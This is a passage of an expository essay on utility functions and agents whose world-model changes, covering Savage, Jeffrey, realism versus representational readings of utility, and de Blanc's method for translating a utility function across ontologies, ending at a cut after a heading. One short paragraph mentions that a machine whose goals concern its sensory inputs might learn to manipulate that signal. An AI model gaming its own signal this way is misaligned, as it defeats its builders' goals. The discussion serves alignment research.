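# Realist and representational readings of utility functions when an agent's ontology changes

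## Preferences, utility functions and changes of world-model

In decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to describe what an agent wants, and a probability function describes what the agent believes. Together they give each of the agent's options a score, and on the standard theory a rational agent takes the option with the highest score.

The scheme assumes a fixed list of outcomes and of ways the world might be. But a person, or a machine that learns from experience, may replace one model of the world with another, and the utilities assigned to things in the old model may then apply to nothing in the new one. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have all asked what such an agent prefers after the change. Their answers differ partly because they disagree about what a utility function is.

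### Preference, utility and expected utility

A preference relation ranks options using statements of the form "f is at least as good as g for the agent". If f is at least as good as g but not the other way round, the agent strictly prefers f; if each is at least as good as the other, the agent is indifferent. Theorists usually assume that the ranking is complete, so that it covers every pair of options, and transitive, so that if f is at least as good as g, and g as h, then f is at least as good as h. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, finds compelling grounds for transitivity but denies that rationality requires an opinion on every pair. He takes more seriously the weaker requirement that an agent be able to fill the gaps in its ranking without contradicting the preferences it already has. An agent that has just met an option it had never thought of has such a gap and is not irrational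 for having it.

Any assignment of numbers that keeps the order of an agent's preferences can represent a bare ranking. Preferences over risky options restrict the numbers further. Steele and Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), use three holidays, with Amsterdam worst, Bangkok in the middle and Cardiff best. Suppose the agent is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 3/4. If they have 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok must have 4. Neither scale is more correct than the other, just as neither Celsius nor Fahrenheit is. On both scales, Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, and that proportion is the real information in the numbers. This is why utility is usually said to be unique up to scale and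 zero point.

The lottery came with its chances stated. In most decisions the agent has to supply them. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, imagines a traveller with an appointment to keep, who can walk and arrive a little late, or take a bus whose arrival depends on the traffic. The traveller thinks heavy and light traffic equally likely and values the results as follows:

| | Heavy traffic (probability 0.5) | Light traffic (probability 0.5) |
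|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | −2 | 1 |
| Walk | −1 | −1 |

The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability of the state in which each arises. For the bus this is (0.5 × −2) + (0.5 × 1) = −0.5, and for walking it is −1. The traveller should therefore take the bus. Walking would be better only if the probability of heavy traffic rose above two thirds. Multiplying every utility by ten and adding twenty gives the bus 15 and walking 10, so the bus still ranks higher. A utility function for an agent assigns numbers to outcomes so that ranking all the agent's options by expected utility reproduces its preferences.

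### Savage's framework and Jeffrey's alternative

The statistician Leonard Savage gave this picture its standard form in a book that first appeared in 1954. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, works with three ingredients. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function that attaches a consequence to each state. His own illustration is a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg, still unbroken, that may be rotten:

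| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg lost | five-egg omelet |

On this definition an act is just its row in the table. Savage's theorem assumes preferences over every possible row, including rows that match nothing the cook could do. The table has six different consequences and two states, so there are 36 possible acts, of which only three are available to the cook. One of the other 33 yields a six-egg omelet if the sixth egg is rotten and no omelet if it is good. Savage wanted to base preference on decisions rather than introspection, so an agent prefers f to g, roughly, if it would pick f when f and g were the only acts available. Most of the preferences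 in his theory are therefore dispositions to choose between options the agent will never face.

His axioms constrain only the preference relation and don't mention probabilities or utilities. The agent's ranking of acts must be complete and transitive. A comparison of two acts must not depend on states in which they have the same consequence (Savage's "sure-thing principle"). If one consequence is better than another, it must be better in every state. If the agent would rather have a prize depend on one event than on another, it must keep that preference when the prize changes. The agent must not be indifferent between all acts. Finally, the states must be divisible finely enough that a strict preference between two acts survives giving one of them any other consequence, however terrible, on a small enough event. The cook's table violates this last axiom because its two states cannot be divided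 further, but adding a supply of coin tosses would fix that.

Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, there exist a probability function P on states and a utility function u on consequences such that f is at least as good as g exactly when the expected utility of f is at least that of g, where

U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)), summed over the states s.

On standard accounts, P is unique and u is unique up to scale and zero point. A proof of this sort is called a representation theorem. It shows that preferences with a certain structure can be described numerically, and how much the numbers can vary while still describing the same preferences. We can infer beliefs from preferences between bets. For example, someone who would rather win a prize on heads than the same prize on tails presumably thinks heads is more likely, provided that the prize is worth as much to them either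 way. Critics of the uniqueness claim focus on that proviso.

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher, did without the separate ingredients. In his theory, as Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, explains, the same objects carry both probability and value, and those objects are propositions. Preferences hold between propositions, utility (Jeffrey's word is "desirability") attaches to propositions directly, and an act is simply a proposition that the agent can make true. That it will rain is a state for a farmer but a consequence for a shaman with a rain dance, as Bradley puts it, and Jeffrey's theory has no need to choose. If p can come true in several mutually exclusive ways p₁, p₂ and so on, then

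Des(p) = Σ P(pᵢ given p) · Des(pᵢ).

The desirability of "I take the bus" is thus an average of the desirabilities of taking it in heavy traffic and in light traffic, weighted by how likely each is if the speaker takes the bus. The agent no longer needs preferences over impossible omelets. But the corresponding theorem, due to the mathematician Ethan Bolker, is weaker, because two probability functions may fit the same preferences and yet disagree about which of two propositions is more likely. The ranking also covers only propositions that the agent thinks possible.

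### Learning a fact and acquiring a new set of states

Suppose the traveller hears on the radio that traffic is heavy. The probability of heavy traffic becomes 1, the bus now scores −2 against −1 for walking, and the traveller walks. This is ordinary updating by conditionalisation. When an agent becomes certain of E, the new probability of any event A equals the old probability of A given E, which is P(A and E) / P(E). The traveller's preference between bus and walking has reversed, but the utilities of the consequences have not changed, and anyone who knew the original probability and utility functions could have predicted the reversal.

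Conditionalisation only removes possibilities. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) describe it as shrinking the agent's universe, and they point out that experience often expands that universe instead. A possibility with probability zero keeps probability zero whatever the agent learns, because the numerator in the formula for conditional probability is zero. If a possibility is missing from the agent's list, the formula can't be applied to it at all.

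Karni and Vierø build states out of acts and consequences. A state specifies which consequence would follow from each act the agent could perform, so two acts and two consequences give four states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are nine states, including the original four. In their example, Columbus could foresee drowning, turning back or reaching India, but could not have listed the discovery of a new continent. If the agent instead discovers a third act, there are eight states, because each of the original four splits in two according to what the new act would bring about. The invention of option trading, for example, added an act whose consequences, gains and losses of money, were already familiar. In both cases the old preference relation covers only acts on the old states, and the theorist has to define a new relation for acts on the larger set.

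In the bus example, suppose the traveller realises that the driver may abandon the bus halfway, a possibility they had never considered, and gives it probability 0.2, with 0.4 each for heavy and light traffic. Walking still has utility −1. If x is the utility of being stranded, the bus has expected utility (0.4 × −2) + (0.4 × 1) + 0.2x, or −0.4 + 0.2x, which beats walking only if x is above −3. The original table determines neither x nor the 0.2 probability. If the new state had led only to consequences already in the table, the traveller would have needed a new probability but no new utility.

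Starting with a list that leaves nothing out might avoid all this. Savage considered taking the complete history of the universe, past and future, as the one world for every problem. His most serious objection was that the idea is vague, and he suspected that nobody could make it precise without losing its universality. Steele and Stefánsson argue in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a theorist may let the states be all the logically possible ones, but a theory meant to describe how an agent reasons has to use the states the agent recognises, and the agent may be unaware of some.

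### Ontological crises

In the cases so far, the old states have survived, whole or in pieces, inside the new ones. Peter de Blanc, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, considered the harder case, where they may not survive, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's ontology, in his sense, is the model it uses to predict and evaluate the results of its actions, that is, the set of states and entities in terms of which it represents the world. If an agent defines its goal over those states and entities and then enlarges or replaces its ontology, de Blanc writes, it faces a crisis, because the original goal may not be well defined in the new ontology. The agent has to resolve this crisis before it can plan towards its goal.

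His example is an agent schooled in classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Its utility function depends on temperature, and therefore on the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum ontology, atoms are no longer fundamental or even clearly defined objects, and the new model may not refer to them at all. The agent can list the new states and predict how they will develop, but has no way to tell which of them it wants. Quantum physics has a perfectly good notion of temperature, but that is a fact about how the two theories relate, and the agent's original utility function does not contain it.

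De Blanc's set-up differs from Savage's in two ways. It attaches utilities to states of the model rather than to consequences, and it separates uncertainty about which model is correct from uncertainty about which state obtains within a model. Only the second kind of uncertainty fits the updating rule above without further work. De Blanc wonders whether to keep the distinction. One could instead give the agent a single large model with utilities for only some of its states, as in the stranded traveller's case, and ask it to generalise to the rest.

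Agents designed with goals that concern only their own sensory inputs avoid the crisis, because the set of possible inputs stays the same when their model of physics changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the builders of a machine care about its effects on the world. Any signal the machine receives is only a proxy for those effects, and the machine might learn to manipulate it. He proposes instead to translate the old utility function into the new ontology.

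Translation assumes that there is a utility function to translate. On the realist reading, utilities and probabilities describe states of the agent that exist apart from its preferences and help to cause them. On the representational reading, they only summarise the pattern in the agent's preferences. This old dispute in decision theory affects how to describe the temperature agent's situation. A realist would say that a state inside the agent is no longer about anything. On the representational reading, the agent has a ranking of the old options that doesn't include the new ones, and no further fact about utilities has been lost.

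On both readings, we have to say what an agent prefers after its ontology changes, and on what grounds. Any value of x gives a new ranking that agrees with every preference the traveller had before, so the hard part is finding something about the agent that favours one value over the others.

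## Decide what the utility function is taken to be

Savage's theorem links an agent's ranking of acts to the functions P and u, but doesn't settle which explains the other. On the representational reading, P and u take the values they do because of the structure of the ranking and our conventions for turning rankings into numbers. On the realist reading, the agent's beliefs and desires explain the ranking. Elliott, in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, describes these as readings of the same formula with opposite directions of explanation, and calls the representational one constructivism. Both sides accept the formula and the proof, so these can't decide between the readings.

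### What preferences are is a separate question

A preference for the bus may be a disposition to take the bus when offered the choice, or it may be the mental state of liking the bus more than the alternative, which usually leads to that choice. Either view is compatible with utilities being real and with their not being real.

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer give the behavioural answer about preferences and the representational answer about utilities. According to Moscati's *On the recent philosophy of decision theory* (2021), they hold that a person prefers x to y if and only if that person would choose x over y given the opportunity, and that "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonyms.

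One can also treat preferences as mental states and utilities as only a way of representing them. According to Moscati's *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too* (2023), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's version of expected utility theory allows this. Their agent ranks lotteries and chooses the one it most prefers. The utility function is derived afterwards, through a theorem, and plays no part in the decision. In Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 version, the agent instead starts with a utility for each outcome, calculates the expected utility of each lottery and picks the lottery with the highest.

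*Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg, 2011) treats preferences as dispositions to behave, but degrees of belief and utilities as something more than those dispositions. The philosopher Daniel Hausman treats all three as mental, and takes a preference to be a judgement that the agent reaches by weighing desires, beliefs, moral commitments and whatever else seems relevant.

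The economists' debate between "behaviourism" and "mentalism" is mostly about preferences. Even if mentalism is right about them, a realist about utility still has to argue that utilities are more than a summary of those preferences.

### The case for a summary

According to Meacham and Weisberg, Savage treated the link between belief and preference as a definition. On this view, to think rain more likely than snow is to prefer staking a given prize on rain to staking it on snow. The philosopher Patrick Maher, whom Elliott quotes, calls attributions of probability and utility "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". The approach is attractive because it replaces vague everyday notions of confidence and desire with exact ones, ties them to something an observer can hope to test, and explains where the numbers come from without anyone having to find a quantity of desire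 inside the agent.

Gul and Pesendorfer's *The case for mindless economics* (2008) is the most combative recent statement of this view. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in it. The first is that only people's choices count as evidence for an economic theory. The second is that a theory's content consists solely of what it implies about choices, so two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. The third is that a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some objective function. Only the second bears on an ontology change, because if it is true, two agents who would make the same choices cannot differ in their utilities, whatever goes on inside them.

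Moscati summarises a milder defence by the philosopher Johanna Thoma. She argues that identifying preference with choice lets decision theorists avoid taking sides on psychological processes they know little about. Moscati agrees that this is a benefit but objects that Thoma leaves out the drawback, since studying those processes may be worthwhile when people systematically violate the theory. An ontology change is another reason to study them, because an agent's choices between old options may be a poor guide to how it will choose between new ones.

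### The case for something real

Dietrich and List defend mentalism, the view that the beliefs and preferences in our theories are real phenomena with the same status as electrons. Physicists can't see electrons directly, but they believe in them because the best theory of the tracks in a cloud chamber requires them. Dietrich and List want economists to treat mental states the same way.

They object to allowing only choices as evidence, because sciences keep acquiring new evidence. The Higgs boson was once a purely theoretical posit, and economists could likewise use verbal reports or physiological measurements. They answer the claim about content with the example of archaeologists, who dig up pots and pans but have theories about how people lived. They think research has to establish whether people maximise anything at all, and they mention Herbert Simon's satisficing, on which people settle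 for an option that is good enough, as a serious competitor to maximisation.

It is less clear how far this supports realism about utilities. Dietrich and List hold that a theory is committed to whatever appears in all of its acceptable interpretations, and they note that an agent's choices between lotteries do not determine the scale or zero point of its utilities. So even a convinced realist will insist only that Bangkok's utility lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, not that it is exactly 4.

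Moscati's more serious objection is that the argument tells us to believe in whatever our best theory posits, but there is no single best theory of decision. In one respectable theory, people maximise over preferences, while another has them applying simple rules of thumb and includes no preferences at all. Taken literally, the two theories contradict each other about what is in the mind. Dietrich and List accept such commitments only provisionally and admit that theories of simple rules are candidates for the best theory, so the disagreement about human beings may be smaller than it looks, since it concerns how much to believe while the evidence is unsettled.

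### What a representation theorem cannot show

Meacham and Weisberg argue that theorems like Savage's can neither establish what degrees of belief and utilities are nor justify the rule that we should maximise expected utility. We can represent a cash machine as a tireless human teller, but that doesn't make it one. Similarly, being able to represent someone's preferences as maximising expected utility doesn't show that the person is maximising it.

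In Meacham and Weisberg's other example, Sherlock Holmes is an expected utility maximiser until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain course of action will put her there, yet he prefers and takes the course that keeps her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old probabilities and utilities, because it derives them from his preferences. Meacham and Weisberg grant that such a person may be impossible, but reply that anyone who raises this objection is adding an assumption about how belief, desire and preference are connected, which the theorem doesn't contain.

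They then ask what kind of assumption it could be. It could be an empirical claim that people's preferences satisfy the axioms and that the resulting functions describe their minds, but the evidence is against this. People reliably violate Savage's sure-thing principle in experiments, and sometimes transitivity too. Many people would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. A weaker claim is that expected utility theory is approximately true of people, but rival theories approximate them better. A still weaker claim is about what people's minds would be like if their preferences did satisfy the axioms. We have no evidence either way about that, because there are many ways of coming to satisfy them.

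If the assumption is instead a definition, "utility" just means whatever the theorem assigns, and most people have no utilities because their preferences violate the axioms. Anyone who does have utilities automatically maximises expected utility, so the advice to maximise it is empty. Suppose Jones attaches the highest expected utility to drinking a glass of whisky but pours it down the sink. He violates none of the axioms as long as his preferences are those of some possible maximiser, perhaps a puritanical one.

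A defender of the representational reading can retreat to the weaker claim that rational agents act as if they maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg think this defeats the argument's purpose, because "acting as if" then means no more than satisfying the axioms, which the argument already assumed rational agents do. This seems right as a point about justification. It matters less to someone who only wants a compact description of what an agent prefers, which is all that the representational reading promises. Bradley draws a related distinction in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* between justifying claims about rational belief and desire and measuring how strongly someone believes or desires something. A realist can use the theorem to measure attitudes while relying on other evidence that they exist.

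Much of the empirical evidence also comes from experiments on people. An engineer might build a machine whose choices satisfied every axiom, and those experiments would then be irrelevant. The case of Holmes would still apply, because satisfying the axioms would not show what produced the machine's choices.

### Guala's dispositions and Moscati's useful fictions

Two philosophers of economics reject both behaviourism and mentalism, for different reasons.

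Guala, in *Preferences*, begins with two men who both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but thinks it is closed tonight. Vincent prefers Bella Napoli and thinks both are open. They make the same choice but have opposite preferences, so a preference can't simply be a choice. We could infer their preferences if we knew their beliefs, and their beliefs if we knew their preferences, but a behaviourist isn't entitled to start with either. Savage's method extracts both together from a large pattern of preferences between acts, but someone still has to say what the acts are. Moscati notes that even Thoma, while defending the behaviourist view, concedes that the theorist should describe options to fit how the agent thinks of them. A change in an agent's ontology may change how it describes its options, and then nobody can list its old and new choices without saying something about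 its model of the world.

Guala concludes that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs. Salt has a disposition to dissolve in water, and people knew this long before they knew the chemistry. Similarly, if Tony falls ill after a pepperoni pizza and then refuses pepperoni three times, first from a gut feeling, then after thinking about it, and finally from habit, he has the same preference each time, although the causes differ.

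In other cases the causes are not psychological at all. Guala describes a hiring committee with three members and three candidates:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Smith | Jones | Brown |
| Member 2 | Brown | Smith | Jones |
| Member 3 | Jones | Brown | Smith |

If the committee's three members vote on two candidates at a time, Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown, and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. The committee's preferences are cyclic, although each member's are transitive. One would fix this by changing the voting rules, not by studying the members' psychology. Guala's slogan is "Sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans". Biologists also attribute preferences to hermit crabs, which are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one when they get an electric shock.

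A follower of Dietrich and List could reply that whatever plays the role of a preference is a mental state, in committees as much as in people. Guala thinks this would help only if a single science explained the preferences of people, groups, crabs and robots, and he doubts there will be one. His account implies that to forecast how an agent with a new ontology will respond, we have to examine the causes of its dispositions. We can use the dispositions to predict what the agent does in familiar kinds of circumstances, but two agents may have identical dispositions towards the old options for different reasons, and then respond differently to a new one.

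Moscati calls his own position "as-if mentalism". He thinks that theorists may talk of utilities, preferences and beliefs, but that these may be fictions, and that a theory containing them is good if it helps to describe, predict or influence what people choose. He compares the situation to quantum physics, where several stories about the unobservable world fit the same phenomena, and he allows that decision theory may one day move beyond as-if mentalism. He doubts that the mechanisms are real mainly because hardly anyone can multiply and add, consciously or unconsciously, in the way that Bernoulli's theory requires. That reason does not apply to a computer programmed to multiply and add. A fiction may also work well only while the options stay the same. Two fictions that fit all of an agent's past choices may give different forecasts once its options change, and we cannot use those choices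 to decide which to trust.

### Zynda's example

Even if the realists are right that the agent has degrees of belief and desire, we have to ask which features of the numbers correspond to anything in the agent. *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (Zynda, 2000) gives an example that shows why this question needs an answer.

The traveller thinks heavy and light traffic are equally likely. If we replace each probability p with 9p + 1, heavy and light traffic each get 5.5, a certain event gets 10, and an impossible event gets 1. These numbers don't satisfy the laws of probability, because the values for heavy and light traffic add up to 11, but it is certain that one or the other will occur, and certainty gets 10. To get the right total, we have to subtract 1 from the sum.

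The usual formula for expected utility breaks down with these numbers. If we treat walking as having the consequence −1 in each of two kinds of traffic, it scores (5.5 × −1) + (5.5 × −1) = −11. If we treat it as having the consequence −1 whatever happens, it scores 10 × −1 = −10. The remedy is to change the formula as well. For each event, multiply the new number by the utility, and then subtract the utility once:

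- Bus: (5.5 × −2 − (−2)) + (5.5 × 1 − 1) = −9 + 4.5 = −4.5
- Walk: 10 × −1 − (−1) = −9

The bus wins, as before. Both scores are nine times the original expected utilities of −0.5 and −1, and this is no accident. Whatever the probabilities and utilities,

Σ [(9p + 1)u − u] = 9 Σ pu,

and multiplying every score by nine cannot change their order. The traveller switches to walking at the same point too, when the probability of heavy traffic passes two thirds, which on the new scale is 7.

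So the traveller's preferences fit maximising something else with degrees of belief of 5.5 as well as they fit maximising expected utility with probabilities of 0.5. Savage's theorem makes P unique only if we require P to be a probability function and use the expected utility formula. Meacham and Weisberg use a similar fact against the philosopher David Christensen, who had argued that rational degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability because only one function coheres with a rational agent's preferences. They replace each probability p with 1/(1 − p) − 2 (and a probability of 1 with infinity), which violates every axiom of probability but keeps events in the same order.

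Zynda concluded that only what all such representations share can be real. Most readers have taken him to mean that only the order is real, so that an agent can think rain more likely than snow but not much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg find this too little to work with. Deciding whether to stake a prize on George W. Bush being an alien or on Dick Cheney being one would take a bit more thought than deciding between Bush being an alien and 2 + 2 = 4, which would take hardly any, presumably partly because of how far apart the degrees of belief are in each case.

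### When two representations describe the same agent

Elliott distinguishes three kinds of realism, according to which changes in the numbers a realist can accept as mere changes of notation.

Numerical realists think that at most one assignment of numbers to an agent's degrees of belief is correct. If the traveller's degree of belief is 0.5, then 5 and 5.5 are both wrong. Elliott suspects that beginners often assume this, and he sees the same assumption in the philosopher Alan Hájek's reply to Zynda, where Hájek argues that a function like 9p + 1 is a genuine rival because it is not a probability function. Elliott agrees that it isn't a probability function. But degrees of belief are states of the agent (probably patterns of connections between neurons), not functions, and a state can have more than one accurate representation.

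Scalar realists allow a change of scale. Multiplying every probability by ten, with the expected utility formula unchanged, makes every expected utility ten times larger and keeps their order the same. Writing 5 instead of 0.5 is like giving a length in inches instead of metres. A scalar realist would not accept replacing each probability p with 9p + 1, because that can change the order unless the formula changes too.

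Structural realists, among whom Elliott counts himself, accept that as well. He again argues from length. If two rods of 2 and 3 metres lie end to end, we add the numbers and get 5. We could instead record a length of m metres as 10 to the power m. The two rods would then measure 100 and 1,000, and we would multiply to get 100,000, which is the number for 5 metres. Physicists would have to rewrite every law that involves length, including the one relating a spring's stretch to the force on it, but springs would behave as they always have.

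He needs a test that allows this change but not every change that preserves the agent's preferences, since allowing them all would return him to the representational reading. His test compares whole theories, each with a formula for scoring acts and a list of the degrees of belief and utilities that it permits. Two theories have the same structure if we can translate beliefs and utilities separately, so that the new number for an event depends only on its old number, and the new utility of a consequence only on its old utility. The translation must also preserve preferences for every permitted combination of beliefs and utilities, not only the agent's own. This condition reflects the realist's idea that belief and desire are independent causes, so that anyone's beliefs could in principle go with anyone's desires. Zynda's example passes because, by the algebra above, translating each p into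 9p + 1 and leaving the utilities alone preserves preferences whatever the utilities are.

An example that fails replaces each probability with its square, so that light traffic gets 0.25, and adds a "risk function" that takes square roots before the agent calculates anything. This turns 0.25 back into 0.5, so the traveller's preferences are unchanged. But the risk function is an extra ingredient in the theory. Either the new theory describes a traveller with a special attitude to risk, which the original traveller lacked, or it splits what p represented into two parts, and the squared numbers are only one of them. The squared numbers don't mean what p meant on either interpretation. Elliott reaches a similar conclusion about representations that change the probabilities and compensate by letting the utility of a consequence vary from state to state.

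The table applies his classification to the traveller, with the scores that each representation gives.

| Degrees of belief and formula | Bus | Walk | Who counts it as the same as the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, expected utility | −0.5 | −1 | everyone |
| 10p, expected utility | −5 | −10 | scalar realists, structural realists, constructivists |
| 9p + 1, subtracting each utility once | −4.5 | −9 | structural realists, constructivists |
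| 10 to the power p, raised to the utility and multiplied | 0.32 | 0.10 | structural realists, constructivists |
| distorted p, with a risk function that undoes the distortion | −0.5 | −1 | constructivists |
| different probabilities, with utilities that vary by state | −0.5 | −1 | constructivists |

The bus comes out ahead in every row, so we can't tell the rows apart by watching an agent choose between the bus and walking. A constructivist thinks the rows describe no real difference between agents. A structural realist thinks the last two rows describe agents with a different psychology, or at least describe the psychology in more detail than the first row does. If the structural realist is right, a realist translating an agent's attitudes into a new ontology must keep beliefs and desires separate, each with its own internal structure, but needn't preserve particular numbers or even a particular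 formula.

### Criteria for a particular agent

The dispute need not be settled for every agent at once. A designer may have programmed one machine to use a utility function, while another machine that makes the same choices contains no such function.

An agent can satisfy Savage's axioms without holding a utility function. A machine could store a long list of acts in order of preference and always take the available act nearest the top. If the list satisfied the axioms, there would be a probability function P and a utility function u that described the machine's choices perfectly, but the machine would contain neither of them.

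The realist reading implies that utilities help to cause preferences, which can be tested with access to the inside of a machine. Suppose we raise the stored value of one consequence and change nothing else. If the machine holds a utility function, every act that might lead to that consequence should gain value in proportion to the probability that it will. If we then change a belief, the stored values should stay the same while the preferences shift as the expected utility formula predicts. A machine that stores only a ranked list of acts would fail, because changing one entry moves one act and leaves the others in their old order. It also has no separate beliefs to change. A machine could also give a mixed result, for instance if it assigns values to some consequences and follows fixed rules about the rest.

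With people the evidence is less direct. Investigators can use people's reports and bodily reactions as well as their choices, as Dietrich and List recommend. Desires that also affected someone's anger or fear would be stronger candidates for being real than numbers inferred only from choices. But people's choices depart from expected utility theory in systematic ways, so whatever they hold is probably not a function u of the kind in Savage's theorem.

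The two readings also set different standards for success after an ontology change. A realist holds that there was an object in the agent, which the new utility function has to preserve. An agent that wanted a region of space at a certain temperature should still want that temperature when it thinks in terms of quantum states, and an observer can be wrong about this even after getting all of the agent's old preferences right. The new function may use a different scale, as Fahrenheit may replace Celsius. But if the utility of a holiday in Bangkok was three quarters of the way from that of Amsterdam to that of Cardiff, it should stay there unless the agent's preferences about the holidays have also changed.

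On the representational reading, the agent had a pattern of preferences before its ontology changed, and success means extending that pattern. The new ranking must cover the new options, agree with the old ranking about the old options, and satisfy whatever axioms we impose. This standard is easier to meet than the realist one. If the bus might stop partway and strand the traveller, any utility for being stranded will do, whether it leads the traveller to ride or to walk. But if the traveller is already disposed to accept or refuse a ride that might end halfway, that disposition is part of the pattern and rules out some utilities.

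## If a utility function is stored, translate it

Suppose tests of a machine's internals show that it stores a utility function over the states of its old model. When the machine adopts a new model, the realist wants the same function to apply to the new states. De Blanc's method gives each new state the average utility of the old states it most resembles.

De Blanc expects that, in practice, a programmer would translate the utility function before switching the agent on. The programmer would give the agent a probability distribution over many possible ontologies, write a utility function for one that people can understand, and translate it into all the others. To explain the method, de Blanc considers just two ontologies, an old one, O₀, and a new one, O₁.

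### The models and the map

The method applies to finite state models. A model of this kind has a finite number of hidden states, which the agent does not observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. The probabilities of the next state depend on the action and the previous state, and those of the reading depend only on the current state. Two sorts of matrix therefore describe the whole model:

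- For each action x there is a transition matrix Tˣ. Its column j lists the probability of each next state if the agent does x in state j.
- There is one output matrix A. Its column j lists the probability of each sensor reading in state j.

The two models may have different numbers of states, but they share the same actions and the same sensor readings.

The map φ runs from new states to old ones. It is stochastic, which means that it assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states and not necessarily a single one. If O₀ has n₀ states and O₁ has n₁, φ is an n₀ × n₁ matrix whose columns each add up to 1. The utility of new state j is then

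U₁(j) = Σ U₀(i) · φᵢⱼ, summed over the old states i.

This is the old utility function composed with φ. Because the columns add up to 1, multiplying all the old utilities by ten and adding twenty does the same to the new ones, so the arbitrary choice of scale and zero point doesn't matter. The relative sizes of the differences between utilities do matter, so this method doesn't work for a machine that stores only a ranked list, which has no utilities to average.

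### Choosing the map

De Blanc sets three requirements for φ. It should depend on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that some one-to-one matching of states makes them behave identically, φ should be such a matching. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should be close to such a matching. The second requirement matters as a special case of the third, although nobody needs to switch between identical models. De Blanc expects the third to apply because both models describe the same reality and so should resemble each other.

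An isomorphism can be run backwards, so he also looks for a map from old states to new ones. He calls it φ⁻¹, although it may not be a true inverse. A search program adjusts both maps to make the sum of four terms as small as possible:

| Term | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) | the result of each action in the new model, and the result of translating to the old model, acting there and translating back |
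| D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) | the sensor readings in each new state, and the readings in its old counterparts |
| Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) | the result of each action in the old model, and the result of a detour through the new one |
| D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹) | the sensor readings in each old state, and the readings in its new counterparts |

(De Blanc's displayed formula has an extra factor in each of the two sensor terms, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible. His prose gives the versions in the table.)

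D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, it equals Σ p log(p/q). It is zero when the two are equal and infinite when an outcome has positive probability under p but zero under q. To compare two matrices, de Blanc sums the divergences of their columns, always taking p from the model's own matrix and q from the translated one.

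None of the four terms includes the utility function, so an agent using this method can't favor maps that make its goal easier to reach. For the same reason, nothing in the search protects whatever made the goal worth having.

### Four locations become five

De Blanc tries the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and stays put if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four locations have utilities 0, 0, 0 and 1. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations.

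He used hill-climbing, which starts from random maps and keeps making small improvements until none is left. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

| | New 1 (left end) | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 (right end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only old location 4 has any utility, so the utility of each new location is its entry in the bottom row, which reads 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. The agent should therefore go to the right end of the longer corridor. De Blanc finds this the most plausible answer, and the only other one he would tolerate is standing one step short of the end.

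The bottom row follows from what the agent's sensors detect. At new location 5 the agent is certain to see the right end, and old location 4 is the only old location with that reading. The second term for this column is therefore −log φ₄₅, which is zero only if φ₄₅ is 1. At new locations 2, 3 and 4 the agent sees neither end, so any probability on old location 4 adds to the divergence. The example is easy because the agent's goal happens to be a place it can see.

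The movements explain why the middle location splits. Suppose φ sent new location 3 entirely to old location 2. Moving left from new 3 leads to new 2, but moving left from old 2 leads to the old left end, which translates back to the new left end. The translated model would give the true result zero probability, so the divergence would be infinite. Sending new 3 entirely to old 3 fails in the same way on a move to the right. Because the corridor is symmetric, the best compromise is to split new 3 about equally between old 2 and old 3.

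The translation is still a compromise. Moving right from new location 3 takes the agent to new location 4, but computing that move through the old model gives new location 4 a probability of only 0.36 and the right end nearly 0.5. De Blanc notes that translating there and back nearly recovers the starting point. This is fair for the old locations, since the two middle ones return to themselves with a probability of about 0.85 and the ends with certainty. New location 3, however, returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28. None of this affects an agent that wants to be at the right end, but an agent that wanted to be at old location 2 would have utility 1 at new location 2 and 0.503 at new location 3, whether or not it had any reason to care about new location 3.

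### How translation goes wrong
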